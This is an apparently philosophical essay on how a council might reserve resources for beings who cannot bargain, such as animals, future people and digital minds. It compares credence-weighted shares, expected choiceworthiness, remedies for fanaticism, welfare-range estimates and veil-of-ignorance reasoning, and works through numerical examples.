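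If the agent divides those 20 evenly, 10 go to the non-bargaining beings and 10 to the bargaining parties, who end up with 90 in total. If it counts the 80 that View A's agent already spends on the bargaining parties, it gives all 20 to the non-bargaining beings. The resulting split of 80 to 20 is still far from equal, but it is the closest to equality that the agent can get.

Lloyd's theory supports the larger figure, because his agents care about how everyone's resources are used, not just their own. It is also hard to see why a sincere believer in equality would give another 10 units to half the population when that half already receives 80. An agent who wanted the greatest total welfare would also not give that half the 10 units, since a unit does four times as much good for the non-bargaining beings.

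One can reasonably argue for the smaller figure by averaging what the theories recommend for the whole budget, weighted by credence. View A recommends reserving nothing and View B recommends reserving 50 units, so the average is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 units. A council that uses this average will reserve half as much as one that gives each theory its own budget. At 60% credence in View B, the average would be 30 units. With separate budgets, View B's agent would have 60 units to spend, and would give 50 to the non-bargaining beings and 10 to the bargaining parties to make everyone equal.

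Under both procedures, the reserved share changes gradually with credence. While credence in View B is below 50%, each additional percentage point adds one unit to the reserved share if the agent takes account of other spending, and half a unit if the council averages. If the council followed only its most credible theory, it would reserve nothing until credence in View B passed 50%, and then 50 units.

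### Splitting a theory into variants

View B might include one version on which everyone has an equal claim to resources and another on which resources should produce the greatest total welfare. If the council has 10% credence in each, each version's agent gets 10 units. Both agents give everything to the beings who cannot bargain, so the reserved share is still 20 units.

The same division can reverse the result of following the most credible theory. Lloyd imagines 98 theories with 1% credence each, all of which call one action best and another worst, and a single theory with 2% credence that ranks the two the other way round. The single theory wins even though 98% of the credence is against it. In the council case, distinguishing five versions of View A with 16% credence each would make View B the most credible theory at 20%. The reserved share would then go from nothing to 50 units without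 anyone changing their mind.

Some voting methods have the same weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple AI agents whose actions depended on votes by competing moral theories. One scheme they considered gives each theory a voting budget equal to its credence. A vote uses up the square of its size, so a budget of 0.4 allows a vote of √0.4, or about 0.63.

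In their example, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours diverting the trolley, and 40% in deontology, here a rule-based morality that forbids causing the harm. Utilitarianism gets √0.6, or 0.77, votes and deontology gets √0.4, or 0.63. Diverting the trolley therefore has 55% of the total vote, and the agent does it. The designer then notices a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and gives each 20% credence. Both still oppose diverting the trolley, but together they now get 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, votes. This is 54% of the new total, so the agent does nothing.

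Under this scheme, five versions of View B with 4% credence each would outvote View A by 1.0 to 0.89. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem in their experiments by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. Splitting a theory then has no effect as long as the variants have the same preferences.

Weighted Nash bargaining also passes this test, because the exponents of identical variants add up. The Moral Marketplace Theory may fail it when there are gains from trade, because it uses Nash's rule without credences as weights. Suppose a contract creates 12 units of benefit for View A and View B to divide. With one representative each, they gain 6 apiece. If View B has two representatives who both value the same gain g, the natural extension of the rule maximises (12 − g) × g × g, and View B gains 8. View B keeps its basic 20 units in both cases. Lloyd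 avoids the problem by using a different rule for trades, which depends only on how the worst-off agent ranks the possible deals, so an identical copy of an agent makes no difference.

Splitting theories could still affect the share by changing people's credences. If people spread their credence over a list of moral theories as the investors spread their savings over funds, they would tend to put about 20% in the inclusive theory when the list has four human-centred theories and one inclusive one, and no division rule can correct for that.

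### Does the method ignore what is at stake?

Credence-weighted shares don't depend on how much good the resources would do. The council's reserved share would still be 20 if a unit did four hundred times as much for the non-bargaining beings, instead of four times, or if there were ten times as many of them. Lloyd acknowledges the general point that his theory's advice does not change when an agent's credence moves from one moral theory to another that makes the same recommendations but treats everything as a hundred times more important.

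Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it prevents improbable theories with enormous stakes from dominating the allocation. They imagine a donor who is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets but has a tiny credence in a religion that promises to save souls from eternal damnation. If she weighed stakes, all her money could go to the religion, whereas proportional shares would give it only a tiny fraction. Someone who thinks animals probably don't matter may want the same protection against their sheer number. But a 20% credence is not tiny, and a council that took it seriously might reasonably want to know whether thousands or trillions of beings were involved.

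Lloyd replies that trade restores some sensitivity to stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The first theory places much more value on a good available only now, and the second on one available only later. If the agents representing the theories spend their shares separately, each gets an outcome worth 750 by its own theory's standards. If the second agent gives the first control of all the early spending in return for control of all the later spending, each gets 1,100.

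The council's agents could do something similar if the council had to divide both farmland and office space. View B's agent would start with 20 units of each. Because hens have little use for office space, the agent might swap all of it for 20 more units of farmland. It would then have 40 units of farmland, where the animals have most at stake.

Such trades move View B's influence from one decision to another, but the agent can offer only what it already owns. If the beings turned out to be ten times more numerous than expected, it would want more farmland but have nothing extra to trade for it. It also cannot trade across decisions if there is only one, so Lloyd's reply helps least when everything is divided at once, as in some proposals for the galaxies.

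How much trade is possible also depends on which choices the council treats as a single decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and they worry that any way of grouping choices, short of planning for every contingency, is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the relevant plans are those the decision-maker can decide on now. This is a sensible limit for one person, but a council can usually set its own agenda. If it settled the farmland and the offices at separate meetings, with no deals across the two meetings, the animals would get 20 units of farmland instead of 40.

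More radically, Lloyd also doubts that anyone can meaningfully compare the stakes under different moral theories. He uses an example close to the council's two views, taken from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend such comparisons. They describe one form of utilitarianism that counts animals and another that doesn't, and argue that saving a human life must be equally important on both, because the two agree about every case involving only humans. Lloyd answers that the human-only version forbids ever treating a human badly to benefit an animal, so one could just as well say that it values humans more, and he sees no principled way to decide between these interpretations.

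If he is right, nobody can say that View B's stakes are larger than View A's. But the council can still recognise that View B's stakes have increased, because that requires no comparison between the theories. If it discovers that there are ten times as many non-bargaining beings as it thought, ten times as many claims depend on the decision according to View B, while nothing has changed according to View A. This doesn't determine how far the share should rise, but it makes a fixed share harder to defend.

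### Whose credences count?

The council case assumes a single credence of 20% in View B, but members of real councils disagree. Suppose five members have credences of 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The average is 20%, which gives the reserved share already discussed. The median is 10%, which would halve that share. If the council used the lowest credence, so that every member had a veto, it would reserve nothing.

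Averaging has a natural justification when the members own equal parts of the resource. If each member divided her 20 units by her own credences, the total governed by View B would also be 20. If the member with 60% credence owned half of everything and the others owned an eighth each, the total would be 35. Separate ownership therefore gives richer members' moral opinions more weight, which is hard to justify if the purpose is to find out what is right.

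Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing an AI's credences on its designer's beliefs or a survey of relevant stakeholders. A survey seems fairer, but the beings most affected cannot answer it. Animals and people not yet born have no credences to report, and anyone including digital minds would have to decide which ones to ask and whether to count a thousand copies of one mind as a single respondent. The people who can answer are mostly those who would give up the resources, and they keep one more unit for each percentage point by which they lower their collective credence in View B. A council could reduce this problem by asking people who have nothing to gain from the division, though such people may be hard to find.

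A designer could also influence the result without changing any basic moral beliefs. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes that an AI should adjust its credences to its situation. In one example, the credences favour utilitarianism at first but strongly favour deontology once adjusted for a particular room. One of the paper's methods caps a theory's credence at the level of the least favourable feature of the context. Because credences must add up to 1, lowering one theory's credence can raise another's without new evidence for it. If a contextual rule capped View A at 40% and left View B at 20%, rescaling them to add up to 100% would raise View B to 33%. Whoever chose the contextual features would then have considerable control over the reserved share.

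### When credences change

If the council's credence in View B rises from 20% to 30%, Lloyd's theory would let the share rise with it. He argues that past beliefs should not govern present decisions, so at each new decision the decision-maker should work out what the agents would have agreed to if she had always had her current credences and evidence. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a technical equivalent, in which designers train an AI under many combinations of credences and can then change the combination without retraining it.

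This makes sense for one person trying to act well, but it would make a reserved share less dependable. If credence in View B fell to 5%, the share would fall to 5 units, even if animals or future people were relying on the larger amount. Agreements between the agents would not be secure either. In one of Lloyd's examples, a theory gives up some influence now in return for 75 of the 100 units that the decision-maker has a 20% chance of receiving later. Once the 100 units arrive, Lloyd recalculates the deal as though the decision-maker had always known they would, and the theory receives only 55.

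Agents also have little reason to save if they expect the council to divide their savings by credence later. Suppose View B's agent invests its 20 units for people who will be born in a century, while View A's agent spends its 80 at once. If the investment doubles and the council adds the 40 units to a new total and divides it by credence, View A's agent receives 32 of them. The council could prevent this by treating the reserved units as the permanent property of the beings they are for, and applying new credences only to unallocated resources.

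The prospect of changing credences does give both agents a reason to support research. Lloyd imagines an infallible oracle that can reveal which moral theory is true. Each agent is certain that the oracle would confirm its own theory, so each is willing to give up some resources for an answer. In the council case, View A's agent controls 80 units and expects to control everything that remains after the oracle answers, so it would support spending any amount below 20 units. View B's agent expects the reserved share to rise from 20 units to half of what remains, so it would support spending any amount below 60. They would therefore agree to spend up to a fifth of the resources to find out whether the non-bargaining beings matter. Real inquiry is fallible, so it would be worth less to both agents.

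## What share follows if numbers and stakes are weighed as well?

A credence-weighted share stays the same whether a decision affects a thousand animals or a trillion. People who think this is a mistake often favour maximising expected choiceworthiness, which here means choosing the division of resources with the highest credence-weighted average value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach as the default for anyone unsure which moral theory is right.

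They argue that we already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. If a bet returns a dollar when the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7, it is worth paying up to ten cents for it, even though the answer is a necessary truth that you could work out. They also describe Sophie, who would never eat an animal that was a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if her decision to eat chicken depended on which it was. Doubts about shrimp and chatbots usually mix factual and moral questions in the same way, so the argument applies well to parties that cannot bargain.

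### Why the council gives nothing, and then everything

Suppose that on View B everyone counts and the goal is to maximize total welfare. A unit for the bargaining parties is worth 1 on both views. A unit for the other beings is worth 0 on View A and 4 on View B. With 20% credence in View B, that unit's average value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the council should reserve nothing. Once credence in View B passes 25%, the average passes 1 and the council should reserve all 100 units.

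If x is the number of units reserved, the expected value of the whole division is

(100 − x) + 0.8x = 100 − 0.2x

This is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. If the first unit is more valuable in one place, the hundredth is more valuable there too, for the same reason.

The rule can favour compromise when a middle option is nearly as good as the best on every view. In one case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare matters significantly and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each extremely wrong on one view and permissible on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both, so she should choose the third. The council has no such option, because with linear values a half-and-half split is only halfway between the best and worst outcomes on each view.

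With diminishing returns, it is best to divide the units between the two groups. As in the weighted bargaining formula, suppose x units produce xᵃ of welfare for the bargaining parties and 4xᵃ for the others. If a is below 1, the best ratio of reserved to unreserved units is (4c)^(1/(1 − a)), where c is the credence in View B. The table shows the number of units reserved.

| Credence in View B | Linear (a = 1) | Nearly linear (a = 0.9) | Square root (a = ½) | Logarithmic |
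|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 14 | 29 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 39 | 44 |
| 25% | any number | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 100 | 86 | 59 | 55 |

With square-root returns, moving from 20% to 21% credence raises the answer by only about two units. But at 20% credence the answer still ranges from 0 to 44 depending on the shape of the returns curve, and the council probably knows less about that shape than about its own moral beliefs.

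The linear result is also less severe than it looks. A council that reserved 20 units anyway would reduce the expected value of the division from 100 to 96. The recommended share jumps sharply near 25% credence, but almost all shares have nearly the same expected value there.

### Putting two theories on one scale

These averages make sense only if a unit of value means the same thing on both views. The council case assumes that a unit for the bargaining parties matters equally on both, a kind of comparison that MacAskill and colleagues accept but Lloyd rejects. If instead welfare of every kind mattered just over a third more on View B than on View A, the council would reserve 100 units rather than none, even with the same credences.

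MacAskill and colleagues show how hard it can be to find an exchange rate between two moral theories' units of value. Annie and Betty each need a drug that would give them nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts each added year as one unit. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who have had less, might count the square root of each person's total years. If both women have lived 16 years, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. If both have lived 64 years, it adds 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second, and there is no better reason to base the rate on one case than on the other.

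The choice of rate can also settle questions about future people. Suppose we set the rate so that average and total utilitarianism have equal stakes in a world with one person. The total view will then determine the answer to almost every real question about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people and the average view's stakes do not. If we instead set the stakes equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will determine almost every answer.

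MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think that many comparisons are meaningful, partly because people have clear intuitions about some of them. That seems right for similar theories, such as two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether fish count. It is less convincing when one theory is about welfare and the other is about rights.

### What goes into the product

For real beings, the figure of 0.8 has to come from several estimates multiplied together:

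probability that the being matters × its capacity for welfare × the number of such beings × the improvement in each one's life per unit of resources

The number of beings belongs in this product when a unit of resources benefits the whole group at once, as money spent on passing a law against cages might. If the beings have to divide the unit between them, doubling their number halves what each receives, and the total benefit stays the same as long as returns are linear.

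The best-known figures for capacity are in Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an individual can experience. The researchers searched the literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits, such as signs of complex decision-making or emotional richness. They combined the results in several models and set the human range at 1.

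| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

A range of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a human's experiences can be at a given time. Humans also live much longer, so it doesn't make three chickens equal to one person. Using the range requires knowing how far a policy moves the animal within it. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, leaving a conventional cage takes a hen from half as badly off as she could be to a quarter as badly off. With a range of 0.332, that would be worth about 0.08 of a healthy human year per hen per year.

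The estimates, which the Rethink Priorities researchers call placeholders, assume that only pleasure and pain matter and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping the first assumption might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. The researchers themselves find it implausible that bees outrank salmon, but they kept that result because they had no principled way to correct it.

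The figures already account for the chance that the animal isn't sentient, so multiplying them by the probability of sentience would count it twice. That probability is very uncertain for some species. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives bees an average probability of 47%, with a range from 4% to 91%. But View A excludes animals even if they can suffer, so a council that takes it seriously would still have to multiply the figures by its credence that suffering is enough to make a being count.

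Medians can also mislead here, because expected choiceworthiness requires averages. If there is a 5% chance that a shrimp's range is 1.149 or more, that chance alone adds at least 0.057 to the average, which is nearly twice the median.

For AI systems, the first factor is the hardest to estimate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an earlier poll in which 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. Most academic experts thought the systems of the time were not conscious. The 39% is a proportion of philosophers, though, not a probability. The question was also whether any future system could be conscious, while a council needs to know how likely the particular systems it affects are to be conscious.

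### How headcount can overwhelm the rest

The number of digital minds is almost as uncertain as their moral status. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with several observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. He makes one forecast from likely demand for products such as virtual friends and another from growth in computing power. The demand forecast has a median of 4.8 million for 2030, with an upper bound of 2.3 billion. Its median for 2045 is 874 million, while an optimistic version of the computing forecast reaches 249 billion for that year.

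Even if we understood the technology perfectly, we would have to decide what to count. One model on one cluster of chips might serve as a virtual friend to a hundred people, and Shiller counts this as a hundred minds because each user has a separate relationship. He assumes a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. Counted by hours of activity, 874 million virtual friends would equal about 31 million minds running without a break. He expects the average forecast, which expected choiceworthiness uses, to depend heavily on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated characters.

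Animal numbers vary even more. Farms hold roughly 25 billion chickens at any time, and a common guess is that ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table multiplies each group's number by its welfare range and compares the result with eight billion humans. It uses the silkworm's median range for every insect and assumes each digital mind has a 1% chance of having a human's full capacity.

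| Group | Number | Welfare range, adjusted for doubt about sentience | Total compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed chickens | 25 billion | 0.332 | 1 |
| Digital minds in 2045, median of the demand forecast | 874 million | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Digital minds in 2045, optimistic computing forecast | 249 billion | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 0.002 | 2.5 million |

A sceptic could divide the insects' welfare range by a thousand, and by another thousand for doubt about whether such small creatures count morally, and the insects' total would still be larger than humanity's. Diminishing returns don't help humanity much either. If each being has logarithmic returns, the best division of a resource is in proportion to the totals in the last column, which leaves humanity 0.00004 of the 100 units.

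The weakest part of the calculation is its last factor, how much a unit of resources improves a life as a fraction of that life's range. The table treats this as equal for every group. If the fraction is at least 2.5 million times as large for a human as for an insect, humans' share is at least as large as insects'. That may well be true today, since nobody knows how to improve ten quintillion lives noticeably, but a civilisation that could redesign ecosystems would have to redo the calculation.

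### Small credences in enormous stakes

A small probability can decide the whole allocation when a theory makes extreme claims about value, just as it can when the number of real creatures is large. Suppose the council moves 0.01% of its credence from View A to View C, on which a unit for the non-bargaining beings does a million times as much good as a unit for the council. View C adds 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 to the average value of a reserved unit. The council should then give away everything, and its 20% credence in View B hardly affects the result.

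Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has 1% credence in a duty-based theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so a robot that maximises expected choiceworthiness enters the right room, against the theory it considers almost certain. Szabo and colleagues prove that, on their definition, no rule is more fanatical than this one.

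Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug could save ten lives by lying, but he has a tiny credence that lying is infinitely wrong, so the average value of lying is negative infinity. He should also have some credence that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Since a similar pair of theories exists for almost any choice, the averages become undefined and the rule gives no recommendation.

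Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) argues for accepting some of these conclusions. One reason is that a series of small steps leads to them. Most people would exchange a certainty of saving one life for a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand. They would probably then accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit. After enough of these exchanges, they hold a tiny chance of a vast benefit, and anyone who objects has to say which step was the mistake. Barrett disagrees in *In Defence of Moderation*, finding it extremely counterintuitive to pass up a sure benefit for an action that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

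MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism also arises outside moral uncertainty. Someone with a small credence in an infinitely good heaven faces the same problem when deciding whether to go to church. They expect a solution to one problem to solve the other. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the proposed solutions will work. MacAskill and colleagues' reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a council that has to announce a number this year can't wait for decision theorists to agree, so it would need one of the available remedies.

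### What the remedies do to the share

The simplest remedy is to leave out improbable theories. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that a reasonable person would give fanatical theories no more than an infinitesimal credence, but MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident, since Kant arguably held such a theory. If the council instead ignored every theory below 1%, someone could remove a theory with 2% credence by describing it as three variants, each below 1%.

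Normalising gives every theory a scale of the same size, so that bigger numbers don't give a theory more influence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. For example, someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying, and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale extends to ten billion lives of agony, would have to treat one lie and all that agony as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average, but they recommend this only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way.

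Both versions depend on which options the council considers, so whoever writes the agenda can change the result by adding options. Suppose equality is best under View B, and each unit by which the reserved share differs from 50 loses one point. If the council considers shares from 0 to 50, the two views' scales are the same length, and View B prevails once its credence passes 50%. If someone adds the shares from 51 to 100, which neither view favours, View A's scale doubles in length while View B's stays the same, and View B prevails once its credence passes one third.

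Capping limits how much value any theory can assign to an option. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) does something similar when it scores groups of animals. Population and welfare range are among its inputs for scale, which gets a final score from 1 to 7. A cap works, but its level needs a justification. If the council caps the value of a unit at 100, View C has almost no effect, but with any cap above 2,000 and linear returns, the non-bargaining beings get everything. MacAskill and colleagues add that a limit on total value can make a decision depend on how much good already exists, and leads to bizarre advice near the limit.

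Szabo and colleagues borrow two remedies from social choice, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging. The highest median gives each option its median score, weighting each theory by the council's credence in it, so a fringe theory can't affect the result however extreme its claims are. Szabo and colleagues prove that this second method is never fanatical. Under it, the firefighting robot would follow the theory in which it has 99% credence.

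The last table applies these rules to the council, with a cap of 100 and a trimmed mean that discards a tenth of the credence at each end. The second column gives the credence in View B at which the reserved share jumps from 0 to 100 when returns are linear. The other columns give the units reserved at 20% credence when returns follow a square root.

| Rule | Jump with linear returns | Square-root returns | Square-root returns, with View C |
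|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 25% | 39 | 99.99 |
| Normalised by range or variance | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Capped | 25% | 39 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| Highest median | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Every remedy deals with View C, but none removes the jump, because the jump comes from linear returns, not extreme theories. Most remedies also reduce View B's influence. The median reduces it most, since a view with less than half the credence gets nothing even when the council takes it seriously. The trimmed mean's 20 units match the credence-weighted share by coincidence, and discarding a twentieth at each end instead would raise the figure to 31.

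Normalising also removes the sensitivity to stakes that was the reason for abandoning credence-weighted shares. Suppose a unit did forty times as much good for the non-bargaining beings as for the council, instead of four times. With square-root returns, expected choiceworthiness would raise their share from 39 units to 98. Normalising by range would lower it from 8 to 6, because View B's range grows more than twelvefold when the stakes grow tenfold. Normalising shrinks large stakes whether they come from a theory's inflated claims or from an accurate count of a great many animals.

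## What share would people demand if they did not know who they would be?

The methods so far start from what the council believes about the beings who cannot bargain. Its members could instead consider what division they would accept if they did not know whether they would be one of those beings. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Somebody who might turn out to be a hen has a selfish reason to provide for hens, so this method can lead the council to reserve a share even if no member cares about anyone else.

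John Rawls made the device famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though the economist John Harsanyi had used a version of it in the 1950s. Harsanyi concluded that the choosers would maximise average welfare, while Rawls concluded that they would protect whoever was worst off. In the council case, Harsanyi's rule reserves all 100 units and Rawls's reserves 20.

### Why Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed

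Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him rich. That is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he has to choose as if he had the same chance of taking anybody's place. In a society of n people that chance is 1/n, so his expected utility (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is

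(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

where u₁ is how well off the first person is, and so on. This is also the average welfare of the society. Harsanyi thinks a rational chooser maximises expected utility, so someone who is both rational and impartial will prefer the society with the highest average.

Rawls's choosers know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or values. He thinks they should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their places, using the maximin rule, which ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, his reasons are that they cannot estimate the probabilities, the choice is extremely serious, and they can never renegotiate it.

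Harsanyi considered maximin irrational. Suppose you live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a crash, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane is. He also thought the rule led to bad ethics. If two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough medicine for one, under maximin it should go to the patient who also has terminal cancer, because he is worse off, even though the other could recover completely. Rawls answered that he meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied that the same problem arises when a whole country decides how to allocate its medical staff.

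Rawls and Harsanyi partly agreed about probabilities. Rawls accepted that if the choosers used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable, but he objected to using any without evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. If someone is offered a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a candidate wins anection and the other paying $100 if he loses, and picks the first, they are in effect treating the candidate as at least 50% likely to win. By the same reasoning, anyone who follows maximin is in effect treating the worst outcome as nearly certain.

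This is a good argument about real gambles, but nobody will assign the council's members to new lives by lot, so no evidence could show that each life has a 1/n chance. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is moral, not technical. Equal chances represent an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one sum, while Rawls's version represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. Harsanyi partly agrees, since he says one can also read the equal chances as a moral principle that everyone's interests start with the same weight.

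Rejecting probabilities doesn't automatically lead to maximin either. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. We can apply them to the council by comparing one being from each side. If the council reserves x units, the bargaining party's welfare is 100 − x and the other being's is 4x.

- Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats the two positions as equally likely, like Harsanyi, and reserves 100 units.
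- Wald's maximin reserves 20 units, which gives both beings a welfare of 80.
- Savage's minimax regret looks at how far each being falls short of the most it could have had. The shortfalls are x and 400 − 4x, and the larger of them is smallest when they are equal, at 80 units.
- Hurwicz's criterion averages the best and worst outcomes, with a weight for optimism. It reserves 20 units if the best outcome gets less than a fifth of the weight, and 100 if it gets more.

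### From the veil to a number

A chooser can be more cautious than Harsanyi's and less cautious than Rawls's. Economists often represent her caution by supposing that she values welfare w at w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or at ln w when γ is 1. The higher her risk aversion γ, the more average welfare she would give up to avoid a bad outcome.

Let p be the fraction of positions that are non-bargaining, and let k be the welfare that a unit of resources produces there, compared with 1 for a bargaining party. Let x and y be the resources per head on the non-bargaining and bargaining sides. With v standing for the way she values welfare, the chooser maximises

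p × v(kx) + (1 − p) × v(y)

At the best division, she cannot gain by moving a small amount from one side to the other. A little more for a non-bargaining being raises its welfare k times as fast, and she values each extra bit of welfare at (kx)^(−γ) there and at y^(−γ) on the other side. A larger group gives her a better chance of benefiting but divides the extra resources among more beings, so p cancels out. Setting the two gains equal gives

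k × (kx)^(−γ) = y^(−γ), and therefore x ÷ y = k^((1 − γ)/γ)

If we call this ratio r, the reserved share is pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p). The table applies this formula to the council case, where p is 0.5 and k is 4, and to a version in which resources do only a quarter as much for the non-bargaining beings as for the council. The second column shows each chooser's caution as the certain welfare she would accept in place of an even chance of 100 or 400.

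| Risk aversion (γ) | Certain welfare accepted | Units reserved, k = 4 | Units reserved, k = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 160 | 33 | 67 |
| Worst-off rule | 100 | 20 | 80 |

When k is 4, caution lowers the share of the non-bargaining beings, even though they are the weaker side in negotiations. They are easy to benefit, and with equal resources they would be four times as well off as the council. A cautious chooser is therefore more afraid of landing on the council and moves resources there. When k is below 1, the non-bargaining beings are harder to help than the council, and caution raises their share. Wild animals may be in this position today, because so little is known about how to improve their lives.

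When γ is 1, these effects cancel and everyone gets the same resources whatever k is. This is convenient for a council that can't estimate k, but that isn't a reason to think γ is 1.

Harsanyi would object to adding risk aversion on top of welfare. He measured welfare by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale derived from the gambles a person will take. Rawls thought that such a scale mainly records attitudes to gambling, which he considered morally unimportant. Harsanyi replied that it shows how much people care about things. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5. On this view, the utilities already include people's caution, so adding risk aversion would wrongly count it twice. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome uses the phrase "the standard objection" for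 the challenge to Harsanyi's case over whether these numbers measure well-being at all.

The formula works on either interpretation. If each doubling of resources adds the same utility to a life, a chooser who maximises average utility will reserve 50 units, just as the cautious chooser does at γ = 1. But to set γ, the council has to decide how cautious people ought to be on one interpretation, and find out how quickly the benefits of resources diminish on the other. Philosophers still disagree about how cautious people ought to be. Lara Buchak has defended a middle position that keeps equal chances but gives extra weight to the worse-off, and Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that her form of the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

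### Who may be behind the veil?

These calculations assume that the chooser might turn out to be one of the beings who cannot bargain, which Rawls did not assume. He held that justice is owed to moral persons, who have a sense of justice and a conception of their own good, expressed in a rational plan of life. He also followed Hume in thinking that questions of justice arise among people with roughly similar powers, each vulnerable to the others' combined force. Most animals meet neither description. However, Rawls was more tentative than many of his readers. Rowlands (2009) points out in *Animal Rights* that Rawls called being a moral person sufficient for a claim to justice and left open whether it was necessary.

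VanDeVeer (1979), in *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position*, proposed a modified veil behind which choosers could turn out to be any sentient creature. In Rawls's design, the choosers can follow complicated reasoning, but the veil stops them from assuming that they will be clever in the society they are designing. VanDeVeer sees no reason why it should let them assume that they will be moral persons. Without that assumption, he suggests, they might forbid treating a sentient creature so badly that it would be better off not living at all, unless it posed a serious threat to others.

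This would rule out the worst factory farms, but it sets a minimum standard rather than a share of resources. The council could comply by keeping nearly everything and giving the animals lives barely worth living, or by having no animals.

Rowlands bases his case on what people deserve. Rawls argued that nobody deserves to be born talented, any more than they deserve to be born rich, so neither should determine what people are entitled to. Rowlands replies that nobody deserves to be born rational or human either. Only a rational being can do the choosing, but it doesn't follow that only rational beings should benefit. Anyone might lose their reason in an accident or in old age, and it would be foolish not to provide for that.

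He also argues that the choosers' relative power is irrelevant, because one person can go through the reasoning alone. He imagines a soul between lives that God allows to choose the rules of the next world, but not which body it will have there. He thinks the soul would rather give up eating lamb than risk being born as a lamb that people eat.

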